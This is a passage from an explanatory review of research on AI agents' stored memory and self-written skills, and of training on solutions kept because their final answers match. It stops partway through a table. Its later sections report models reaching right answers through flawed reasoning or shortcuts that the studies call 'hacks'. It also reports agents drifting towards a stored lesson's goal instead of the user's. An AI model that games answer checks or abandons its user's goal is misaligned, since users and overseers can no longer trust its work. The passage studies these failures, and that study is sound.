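| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
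| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then got worse. Some of the decline is an artefact of comparing the final score with the best of several, which tends to be a lucky one. Comparing the final score with the score without memory avoids this problem. On that comparison, two models ended ten points lower, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points higher. Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell to its starting level or below, but their table contradicts this for Claude Sonnet 5. Long prompts don't seem to explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by less than four points.

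The advantage of keeping runs also appeared outside puzzles. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with a log of runs in its prompt that had been shortened but not merged or turned into general rules. With three published methods that distil lessons from the same runs, it completed between 57% and 75%. The results were closer on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the lesson methods reached 74%, ahead of every version of the log.

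### When deleting the lesson isn't enough

Wang and colleagues, who compared memory designs, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty lesson during a task, the system stores the run, and a model later reads that run and writes a new lesson with the same fault. The fault can therefore return after an operator has deleted the original lesson, unlike a mistake that the agent copies directly from a stored record.

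Suppose the refund agent from the first section, with its lesson "count 30 days from purchase", handles ten returns in which counting from delivery would give the same answer. All ten runs pass the check. An operator notices the bad lesson and deletes it. The next time a model summarises recent successes, it finds ten approved runs that count from the purchase date and writes the lesson again. To stop the cycle, the operator would also have to remove those runs or mark the purchase-date step in them as wrong. The Self-Confirmation Trap involves a similar misreading of a single run, but in the refund example an earlier lesson shaped the runs being misread.

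Anti-Persistence, a design by Wang and colleagues, keeps runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves similar runs and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can be action patterns from successes, a higher-level plan, or warnings based on failures. The system chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, and it discards the guidance after the task.

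They compared the design with others on three benchmarks and three models, always on held-out tasks. The averages over the nine combinations were:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and runs | 49.3% |
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence beat stored runs and stored lessons in all nine combinations. Its lead over stored runs is also evidence for summaries, because in most of its options a model summarises runs. However, the model writes this guidance fresh, with the current task in view.

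The lead over stored lessons could have other causes, such as how the system chooses among its options. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test. The agent used newly written guidance in both conditions, and the only difference was whether the system kept that guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
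| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the guidance hurt performance in every case, and on ALFWorld Llama-4-Scout did slightly worse with it than with no memory (29.3%). But the test doesn't show that the kept guidance was false, because sound advice written for one task may still distract an agent on the next.

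Checking lessons before storing them helped only in part. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each new lesson before Qwen3-Coder-Next could store it, which raised success with stored lessons on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But Anti-Persistence scored 56.0% with no stored lessons, and its score fell to 44.0% when they added the approved ones. Wang and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

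Evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues flag a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. They then trace each new lesson back to the lessons that were in the prompt during the runs that produced it. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than lessons without one, by as much as 55 percentage points.

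This is an association, and hard tasks could produce it without any inherited mistake. A sound lesson will look harmful if the agent retrieves it mainly on difficult tasks. So will new lessons drawn from those tasks, because the agent will retrieve them on difficult tasks too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't rechecked the totals against the detailed logs. Showing a causal link would require planting a known error in a lesson, deleting the lesson, and checking whether the same error returned in later lessons.

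Anti-Persistence wouldn't rule out a wrong rule coming back. Temporary guidance still affects the run, which the system keeps. If the refund agent's memory held its ten approved cases, a model could derive the same wrong rule from them for every new customer.

### How much attention agents pay to lessons

A wrong lesson does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents rely on stored experience by tampering with the contents of four memory systems, for instance by swapping in material from unrelated tasks, and measuring the change in success. Agents usually did much worse when the stored runs were wrong for the task, but their scores often barely changed when the lessons were wrong.

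The pattern held even in ReasoningBank, which gives the agent lessons but no past runs. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four types of web task that Zhao and colleagues tested, but replacing the lessons' text with meaningless symbols made little difference. Some of ReasoningBank's benefit may therefore come from having an advice section in the prompt, whatever it contains.

Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons why models make little use of the lessons: many lessons are too vague to guide a specific action, the model gives most weight to what has just happened in the current run, and its training is already sufficient for some tasks. Larger models performed better overall but made no more use of the lessons.

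This limits the damage from bad lessons as well as the benefit from good ones, though tests with scrambled text probably understate the damage. A model can disregard a row of symbols more easily than a clear, plausible instruction that is wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with EDV, agents repeated a specific mistake more often when the bad lesson was in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that telling the model to treat its lessons as tentative hints raised its score from 47.9% to 66.3%, which would be hard to explain if the model had been ignoring them.

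Wang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect lessons of the same kind. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, one with the right procedure and one with a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The content clearly mattered here, but the correct skills helped more than the incorrect ones hurt. With the incorrect skills, the agent completed only about one fewer task than with none, perhaps because it was already failing most of the tasks.

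Lessons that mislead an agent are often not false. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on a shopping site, 45% of these tasks failed because the agent drifted towards a goal the lesson suggested instead of the user's, 32% because it relied on false assumptions about the page, and 23% because it drew a conclusion too early.

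### Why agents still need summaries

Stored runs have their own problems. Their number grows without limit as an agent works, and each one is full of details that apply to a single task. Despite their results, Zhang and colleagues don't regard storing runs as a long-term answer, because an agent also has to combine what it learned in different situations. Adding more runs to the prompt doesn't always help. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, success fell from 96.0% to 91.3% when the system retrieved up to ten runs instead of five.

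Repeated summarising can also correct a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an ALFWorld agent that repeatedly consolidates its experience. The agent searched for an apple and a potato and ran out of steps without finding either. After it found both kinds of object in later attempts, its stored account changed to attribute the early failures to the number of steps searching takes. The same memory kept knowledge about using a desk lamp while the details of individual tasks faded. This is what consolidation is meant to achieve, though the example is a single run in abridged form.

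The results so far come mainly from systems that rewrite or discard their lessons. A system can instead write a lesson once, leave it unchanged and keep the run it came from.

### Linking a lesson to its evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a system called WikiTrace. Each lesson links to a short explanation of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that run. The agent sees all the lessons at the start of a task. It is instructed to open the source if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

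To see what goes wrong without such links, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures from five memory systems, including their own, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model judge compared each failed run with a successful one and attributed 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task. The agent misused a valid item in 45 cases and overlooked a better one in 28. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 failures.

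One of the wrong items was a stored rule for ALFWorld tasks in which the agent must examine an object under a lamp. According to the rule, the task was complete once the object lay next to the lit lamp. The run from which the rule was derived contradicted this, but an agent with only the rule could not discover the error.

Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time when rerun without memory, 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the lessons and their sources. Even without their sources, the lessons therefore made the agent more reliable on balance. This is a better result than the work of Zhang and colleagues would suggest, and one likely reason is that WikiTrace never merges or rewrites its lessons.

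Agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. They outperformed agents with the lessons alone by the widest margin, 17.3 points, when they looked for a specific fact after an action had failed. Each task cost about 17% more than with the lessons alone. Every lesson goes into the prompt, so the prompt grows as the memory does.

A link to the original run helps an agent check a lesson only if the run contains the evidence needed. The lamp rule was easy to refute because the run included what happened next. In the refund agent's run, the agent counted from the date of purchase and the refund was correct, so an agent that opened the run would find apparent support for the wrong rule.

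To expose a rule like that, the system has to try it on a case where it should fail. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this test part of deciding whether to store a lesson. They found that lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, especially when the lessons were broad. Narrowing the conditions made some harmful lessons useful.

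Their system therefore writes each lesson with an explicit condition and tests it before storing it. The lesson must raise the average score on similar tasks by at least a set amount, while staying below a maximum failure rate on look-alike tasks and a maximum loss on tasks the agent could already solve. If the lesson helps but fails in one identifiable kind of situation, the system narrows the condition once and tests it again. With this procedure, 3.6% of the stored updates were harmful.

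A single test case with a late delivery would be enough for the refund lesson. But the system uses only test cases whose results it can verify, so someone would first have to supply the correct decision for a late delivery, which would also supply the rule the agent had misunderstood.

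## Self-written skills and explanations in finance, medicine and other specialist fields

Someone who knows the shop's policy can find the error in the refund lesson by trying it on a late delivery. In finance, medicine or hydrology, whoever checks a stored record often lacks the equivalent knowledge. A general validator can confirm that a procedure runs and reads well, but the error may be in a unit, a convention, a data source, an exception or the choice of method, which only a specialist would think to question.

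### Procedures that run and read well

One task in *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skills for specialist work, asks an agent to use US streamflow records to find places at risk of flooding. The US Geological Survey's standard method uses a statistical distribution called Log-Pearson Type III. Without a skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. A program that fits another distribution still runs and returns a plausible list of places. With a curated skill that named Log-Pearson Type III and gave the function calls, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

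In another task, an agent had to calculate how far an earthquake was from the nearest plate boundary. It picked the right earthquake and the right formula for distances on a sphere, but it used the wrong coordinates for the boundary and answered 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km. The run passed seven of eight tests. The error in Agent KB's protein-file rule concerned an exception, and the error in the travel-certificate lesson concerned a prohibition.

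Medical explanations can hide errors in the same way. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares how a smaller and a larger Qwen model answered the same exam question. Both explanations are fluent, confident and about equally long, but one gets an anatomical fact wrong and so reaches the wrong answer. Checking the answers against an answer key catches this error, but it would miss the same false fact in an explanation that reached the right answer.

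### Skills written before the work

In SkillsBench's self-written condition, one session reads the task, inspects the files and writes a skill following Anthropic's official guide to writing skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then uses the skill to do the task. Li and colleagues compared this condition with no skill and with expert-curated skills on 87 tasks, with three runs per task.

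| Skill available | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Expert-curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

The February 2026 version of the paper reported an average loss of only 1.3 points. In that version, an agent wrote its skill and solved the task in the same session. Li and colleagues have since separated the two steps, moved to newer models and revised the set of tasks, so the larger loss in the later version doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

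In both versions, the agents wrote their skills in advance instead of distilling them from completed runs, and no validator checked the skills before use. The results provide little evidence about skills distilled from successful runs, which would at least contain steps that had worked once.

### Why the self-written skills did badly

Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, chosen for extreme differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skill. Codex and Gemini CLI nevertheless had the largest losses, even though a skill can't mislead an agent that doesn't open it. Missing runs could account for at most about three points of the loss, so much of it remains unexplained.

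With Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and writing the skill sometimes used up the whole trial. In one case, the first session produced a correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended before the second session delivered anything.

One skill did contain a harmful error, in a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The skill listed the coordinates' unit as millimetres, and its script applied a thousandfold conversion. In two runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and got every other step right, but the mass was off by a factor of 1,000.

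Suppose the scanned object fills 80 cubic units and its material weighs 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre. It weighs 200 grams if the unit is a centimetre and 0.2 grams if it is a millimetre. The script runs either way. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres, but ten days after these runs the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept millimetres too, so even they evidently found the right unit debatable.

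With the most successful self-written skill, Claude Code always solved a task that it never solved with the curated skill. But the skill was written during a session inside the test environment, and it listed the faulty components of the app in that environment and the identifiers the test would check. A validator that tries each skill on its original task would keep this one, although it would be of little use on another app.

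The curated skills also fit their tasks closely. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the skills for one flooding task name the data service, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting flood days. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of the time with the curated skills at hand and 40.1% when it had to search for them among 34,000 public skills. With only the public skills, it passed 38.4% of the time, three points more than with no skills at all.

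### Documents and calculators in finance

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, separated the written part of a skill from its code. They gave agents 12 kinds of investment task and scored the answers, mostly from 0 to 1, against a hidden answer key. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) reports the same main experiment, so it isn't independent evidence. Agents that wrote their own skills again did so at the start of an attempt, before the work, and had 12 turns for everything.

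| What the agent had | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 0.366 |
| Self-written skills | 0.371 |
| Expert documents | 0.422 |
| Expert documents and tested code | 0.528 |
| Tested code | 0.561 |

These averages cover eight models and exclude a ninth that never finished within the limit. Code accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the documents to the code lowered the average. Bek and colleagues attribute this to the turns agents spent finding and reading the documents.

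Documents helped most with naming a portfolio's main risks, where they raised the score from 0.023 to 0.382. Part of this gain came from the document listing the exact labels that the scorer accepted. Bek and colleagues later corrected three scoring problems for the six models that had run reliably. The corrections reduced the gain from the full curated package from 0.376 to 0.079 on this task, but only from 0.218 to 0.192 across all tasks, so curated skills kept most of their overall advantage.

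### Conventions that change the answer

FinSkillBench describes typical mistakes in detail. One is miscalculating turnover, the share of a portfolio that a set of trades replaces. The benchmark uses one-way turnover, which adds up the sizes of all the changes in weight and divides by two. If an agent sells shares worth 12% of the portfolio and buys others worth 12%, the turnover is 12%, within a limit of 20%. An agent that forgets to halve the total gets 24% and rejects a permitted trade.

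Agents also often misuse the Black–Litterman model by starting from a ready-made list of expected returns. The model is meant to combine an analyst's views with the returns that market prices imply. These implied returns are π = δΣw, where w holds each company's share of total market value, Σ describes how share prices move together, and δ is investors' aversion to risk. The formula works with either list and produces a portfolio, but with the ready-made list, the result no longer starts from the market's view.

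A third mistake is mixing up percentages and decimals in stress tests, which estimate a portfolio's loss in a crisis. FinSkillBench treats this as the agent's error, but in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek and colleagues found that the tasks gave inputs in whole percentages and expected answers in decimals without stating either format. After the corrections, the gain from curated skills on stress tests fell from 0.321 to 0.181, because some of what looked like missing financial knowledge was confusion over the format.

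### A ratio in mixed units

FinSkillBench's answer key appears to contain a unit error. The Sharpe ratio divides a portfolio's return, minus the risk-free rate, by its risk, and both must cover the same length of time. One printed answer gives an expected return of 0.077% per day, a risk of 10.76% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.0071. According to the paper's description of the data, the risk estimates are annual, so the answer seems to combine a daily return with an annual risk.

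| Units | Return | Risk | Ratio, ignoring the risk-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily return, annual risk | 0.077% | 10.76% | about 0.007 |
| Both annual (252 trading days) | 19.4% | 10.76% | about 1.8 |

Only the mixed units reproduce the printed ratio. The mismatch may also affect tasks where agents have to match portfolio weights. For these, the program maximises μᵀw − r − λwᵀΣw, where w now holds the portfolio's weights, μ the daily expected returns, Σ the annual risk estimates, r the risk-free rate and λ the penalty for risk. Unless λ allows for the difference, risk counts 252 times as heavily as it would if both estimates used the same units, and an agent that used consistent units could lose marks.

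Bek and colleagues checked 320 answers for properties such as whether the weights add up and the limits hold, and repeated each calculation from the stored inputs. They found no errors, but weights can add up whatever the units, and repeating the calculation repeats the unit mismatch. Before the evaluation, they found and fixed two other bugs, one of which had put limits on portfolios that were supposed to have none.

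### A portfolio that breaks its mandate

*Knowledge or Calculator?* also follows a portfolio through nine stages, from the client's mandate to the final trades. GPT-4.1 went through the stages 33 times with correct inputs at every stage and 33 times using its own earlier outputs as inputs. Every portfolio obeyed the mandate when the inputs were correct, but none did when GPT-4.1 relied on its own outputs, even though the portfolio weights were close to the best possible ones (0.934, where 1 is a perfect match).

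The problem began in the first stage, where the model turned the mandate into a list of limits that the next stage could only partly read. For example, if the mandate caps each holding at 5% and the model records this as "max_position", but the next stage looks for "max_weight", that stage builds the portfolio without the cap. In the experiment, the limits on single holdings, sectors, sensitivity to the market and deviation from a benchmark all disappeared.

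The later stages checked the portfolio against the same incomplete list. Monitoring, stress testing, risk identification and remediation all received perfect scores, but a final comparison with the original mandate then found the breaches. If a system stored these runs because the risk checks had passed, later agents could learn to omit the limits when reading mandates.

The experiment covers one model and one mandate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The optimizer also couldn't express two of the limits, so the failure was partly due to the tools.

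### Wrong skills and empty skills

A self-written skill can fail because it is wrong or because it is correct but adds nothing. The 3D-scan skill misled the agents that used it. Li and colleagues' earlier version gives an example of a skill that added nothing, which advised agents to "use pandas for data processing" without saying how to use that data library.

In finance, the average gain of 0.005 fits either explanation. The experts' documents added only 0.056 on their own, largely because many of the tasks depend on precise calculation. Even a perfect self-written document might therefore have added little, and the agent also used turns to write it. In a smaller follow-up, Bek and colleagues no longer truncated long documents. Self-written skills then raised scores by 0.039 over no skill, and comparable expert documents scored 0.066 higher than the agents' own.

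The agents' documents were therefore somewhat useful on average in the follow-up, though less useful than the experts'. That average could include harmful skills as well as helpful ones. Neither benchmark reports how many of the self-written skills a specialist would call wrong, so a validator's false acceptance rate for them is unknown.

### Right medical answers with wrong reasons

In *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment*, Zhang, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2023) found inconsistencies between GPT-4's medical answers and the reasons it gave for them.

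In 2025, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* measured how often models gave right answers for wrong reasons. QUADAS-2 is a checklist for judging the quality of studies of diagnostic tests. Four models each answered its 11 questions about ten articles, and the researchers compared their answers and reasoning with those of human experts. Of the 440 answers, 321 were right for the right reasons and 13 were right for the wrong ones, so about 4% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. The worst model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had flawed reasoning in 7 of its 81 right answers, or about 9%. These counts are small, and judging a study's quality differs from diagnosing a patient.

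Evidence on diagnosis is mixed. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a physician compared two models' explanations of 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model wrote each one. The physician found the explanations about equally clear but preferred one model's on medical substance. This preference doesn't measure how often either model's explanations were wrong.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that diagnosis and reasoning scores never differed by three points or more in 3,033 combinations of case and model. Good diagnoses therefore usually came with good reasoning, but reasoning that contained a single wrong fact could still score less than three points from the diagnosis.

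None of these studies stored the explanations and tested them on later cases, so the effect of reusing them is inferred. At the 4% rate, a memory bank with 1,000 correct answers would contain about 39 flawed explanations, each labelled as a success.

Suppose a model must judge whether a study left an appropriate interval between the test being evaluated and the reference test. It answers yes because patients had both tests within two weeks of admission. The answer is right, but only because both tests were on the same day. In the next study, patients with a short infection had one test on day 1 and the other on day 13. An agent that copies the stored reasoning would answer yes again, even though the infection may have cleared between tests.

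Training on explanations could spread such errors too. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used a model judge to check the facts in each reasoning step of medical models trained on another model's explanations. The medical models' answers improved after training, but their reasoning got worse.

### Bringing in specialist knowledge

Expert curation has the strongest evidence, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of reviewing an agent's work. In both benchmarks, people wrote or selected the curated skills, many of which include tested code. Li and colleagues accepted only 87 of 400 submitted tasks after reviewing the skills and running agents with and without them. Neither benchmark had experts correct the self-written skills and then retest them. The closest evidence is EDV's retail experiment, where correcting a false lesson helped more than deleting it.

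Expert review is also expensive, and experts don't always agree. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, far more than specialists could read. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated models' explanations of their predictions about patients. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so one clinician's approval is weak evidence on some questions.

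A model judge could do part of the work. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, a judge's verdicts on the reasoning of 12 models largely matched the experts'. Its precision was 0.849, so experts disagreed with about 15% of what it accepted.

Executable checks can apply a domain rule without a specialist present. The final check in the mandate experiment caught all 33 faulty portfolios because it used the client's original limits. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models on rating the risk of bias in medical studies. Qwen3 32B was right 35% of the time when it rated each section directly and 58% when explicit rules determined the ratings, though the rules didn't help in every section.

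A check can also be too loose to help. One self-written skill in SkillsBench, for measuring vital signs by radar, included a plausibility test with a range so wide that it accepted the script's own implausible result. The curated skill calculated the result a second way and compared the two.

Records can also state when they apply. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as including a condition C, which takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it doesn't. Even curated skills lowered scores on 13 of SkillsBench's 87 tasks. Li and colleagues trace the cases they examined to procedures that were correct in principle but too heavy or brittle for the task, with no stated limits. They propose that each skill list its limits, its expected cost and a simpler fallback, but they haven't tested this. The best evidence for stating conditions is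 the experiment in the previous section, where narrowing the conditions made some harmful lessons useful.

Stating a source helps a reviewer trace a rule. Sha and colleagues generated part of their library from papers and technical documents, and they link each claim in that part to an exact quotation. Their quality scores come from GPT-5.2, without outside validation. A quotation can show that a turnover formula comes from a respected textbook, but the reviewer still needs the client's contract to know which convention applies.

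## Mathematics solutions kept because the final answer is right

Most mathematics problems in training sets have one agreed answer, unlike many tasks in finance or medicine. A developer can therefore check a million solutions against an answer key at almost no cost and without a specialist, then train a model on the ones that match. But this check also lets in solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

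### Sampling solutions and keeping the ones that match

The standard method is rejection sampling. A model writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those with the wrong final answer, and the developer trains a model on the rest. The trained model can then write the next batch. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, give the rule in symbols. For a problem x, a model T writes K solutions, and the filter keeps the subset Y⁺(x):

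Y(x) = {y₁, …, y_K}, with each y_k drawn from T(· | x)

Y⁺(x) = {y in Y(x) : corr(y) = 1}

Here corr(y) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If answer checking is perfect, the filtering formula from the first section gives a retained precision of s/(s + f), the fraction of correct-answer solutions that are sound. Real answer checking is less reliable. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and that superficial cues can sway model judges.

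In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this loop to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt and had the model write a rationale and an answer for each problem. They kept the rationale if the answer matched the known one, trained the model on the kept set and repeated the process. They restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the trained model scored 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained on the answers alone.

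The method assumes that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This is probably true on average, but with five answer options a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks produce many poor rationales, and they describe filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

### Reasoning written to fit the answer

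A problem that the model never solves yields no training example. STaR therefore has a second step, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization. They show the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the model reaches that answer, they add the reasoning to the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. This raised the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5%, but the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

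The hint makes the answer check much weaker. A right answer is normally some evidence of good reasoning, because bad reasoning often leads to a wrong answer, but a model that has seen the hint can copy the answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote before.

Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24, and the question asks for the longer side. A model that already has the answer, 6, might write "the two sides add up to 10, so the longer one is 6". Both statements are true, but the argument never uses the area. A model that learns to reason this way can't solve the same problem with an area of 21, where the longer side is 7.

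Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling with more randomness instead of giving hints. The model then reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those solutions made the model worse. In arithmetic, its written working gradually became nonsense.

### Why rare successes are more often flawed

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early estimate of how often right answers come with flawed reasoning. They read one solution by Minerva, Google's family of models for quantitative problems, to each of 100 problems from MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. An estimated 8% of the right answers had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest of five levels. The model solved 27.6% of the benchmark on a single try, so these estimates are probably based on only a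 few dozen right answers.

They also sampled 256 solutions per problem and looked at problems where the majority answer was wrong and only one sample reached the right answer. About 30% of those lone correct-answer solutions were flawed.

Right answers to hard problems can be much more likely to come from faulty reasoning than right answers to easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning on any attempt, and that its chance of solving a problem soundly is 80% if the problem is easy but only 0.2% if it is hard. Then about 2% of its right answers to easy problems come from faulty reasoning (2/82), compared with 91% of its right answers to hard ones (2/2.2).

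Now suppose a training set draws on 50 easy and 50 hard problems, and the developer keeps one right solution per problem, chosen at random:

| Attempts per problem | Easy problems with a kept solution | Hard problems with a kept solution | Flawed solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 2 (5%) |
| 16 | 50 | 15 | 15 (23%) |
| 256 | 50 | 50 | 47 (47%) |

More attempts add solutions to hard problems, where most of the right answers are lucky. If the developer instead kept every solution with a matching final answer, the flawed share would stay at about 5%, but 97% of the examples would come from easy problems.

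*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several search and ranking methods for choosing among sampled solutions. People checked the selected solutions, and none of the methods substantially reduced the share with flawed reasoning.

### Do numeric answers guarantee sound reasoning?

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) thought the problem was minor in mathematics. They wrote in *Self-Explore* that when a question has many possible answers, as with numbers, a correct answer strongly indicates that the rationale is free of errors. They excluded true/false and multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy.

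*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a larger scale. The researchers collected solutions from 12 open models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first wrong step, if any, in each. Three annotators checked each solution, with up to two more added if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed.

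| Source of problems | Right answers examined | With a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH (school competitions) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

Hwang and colleagues were therefore roughly right about GSM8K but less so about MATH, the two benchmarks they used. On the hardest set, checking only the final answer would keep more flawed solutions than sound ones. The share of flawed solutions depends on how strict the reader is. Zheng and colleagues also counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, which may partly explain why their rate on MATH is more than twice the Minerva estimate.

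### Six ways to be right by mistake

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how flawed reasoning reaches a right answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An automated process first proposed types of error, and then four people reviewed the model's solutions. The reviewers set aside five problems, four of them because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence.

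| Type | Invented or simplified example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the right value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
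| Errors that don't affect the outcome | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

One of their examples contains three of these errors. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy

f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1 = f^(g(n)+1)(n) + g^(f(n))(n)

for every n, where f^k(n) means applying f to n k times. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which makes both sides n + 1. The model tried two other pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the right pair without explaining where it came from, checked it only for n = 1 and declared it a solution. In trying to rule out other pairs, it confused applying f twice with squaring n. An answer key would accept this solution.

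A model trained on many such examples could learn to guess a pattern and test a few small cases. If asked whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n, it would find primes for n = 1, 2 and 3 and answer yes. The pattern holds up to n = 39 and fails at n = 40, where the result is 41 × 41.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model give only final answers. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The model may have memorized some answers from its original training data, although Mang and colleagues say the link between memorization and miracle steps is only a correlation.

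### Evidence from newer models

More capable models still reach right answers through flawed reasoning, but estimates of how often depend on what counts as a flaw. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to expert-level physics problems by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models checked the steps separately, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

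Most of these errors were minor. In eight cases, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, it made a false side remark, and in another seven, it made a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. Part of one question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge shifts a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

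Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used a broader definition, counting a right answer as a "hack" if the model replaced the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search. A panel of model judges assessed solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged as hacks |
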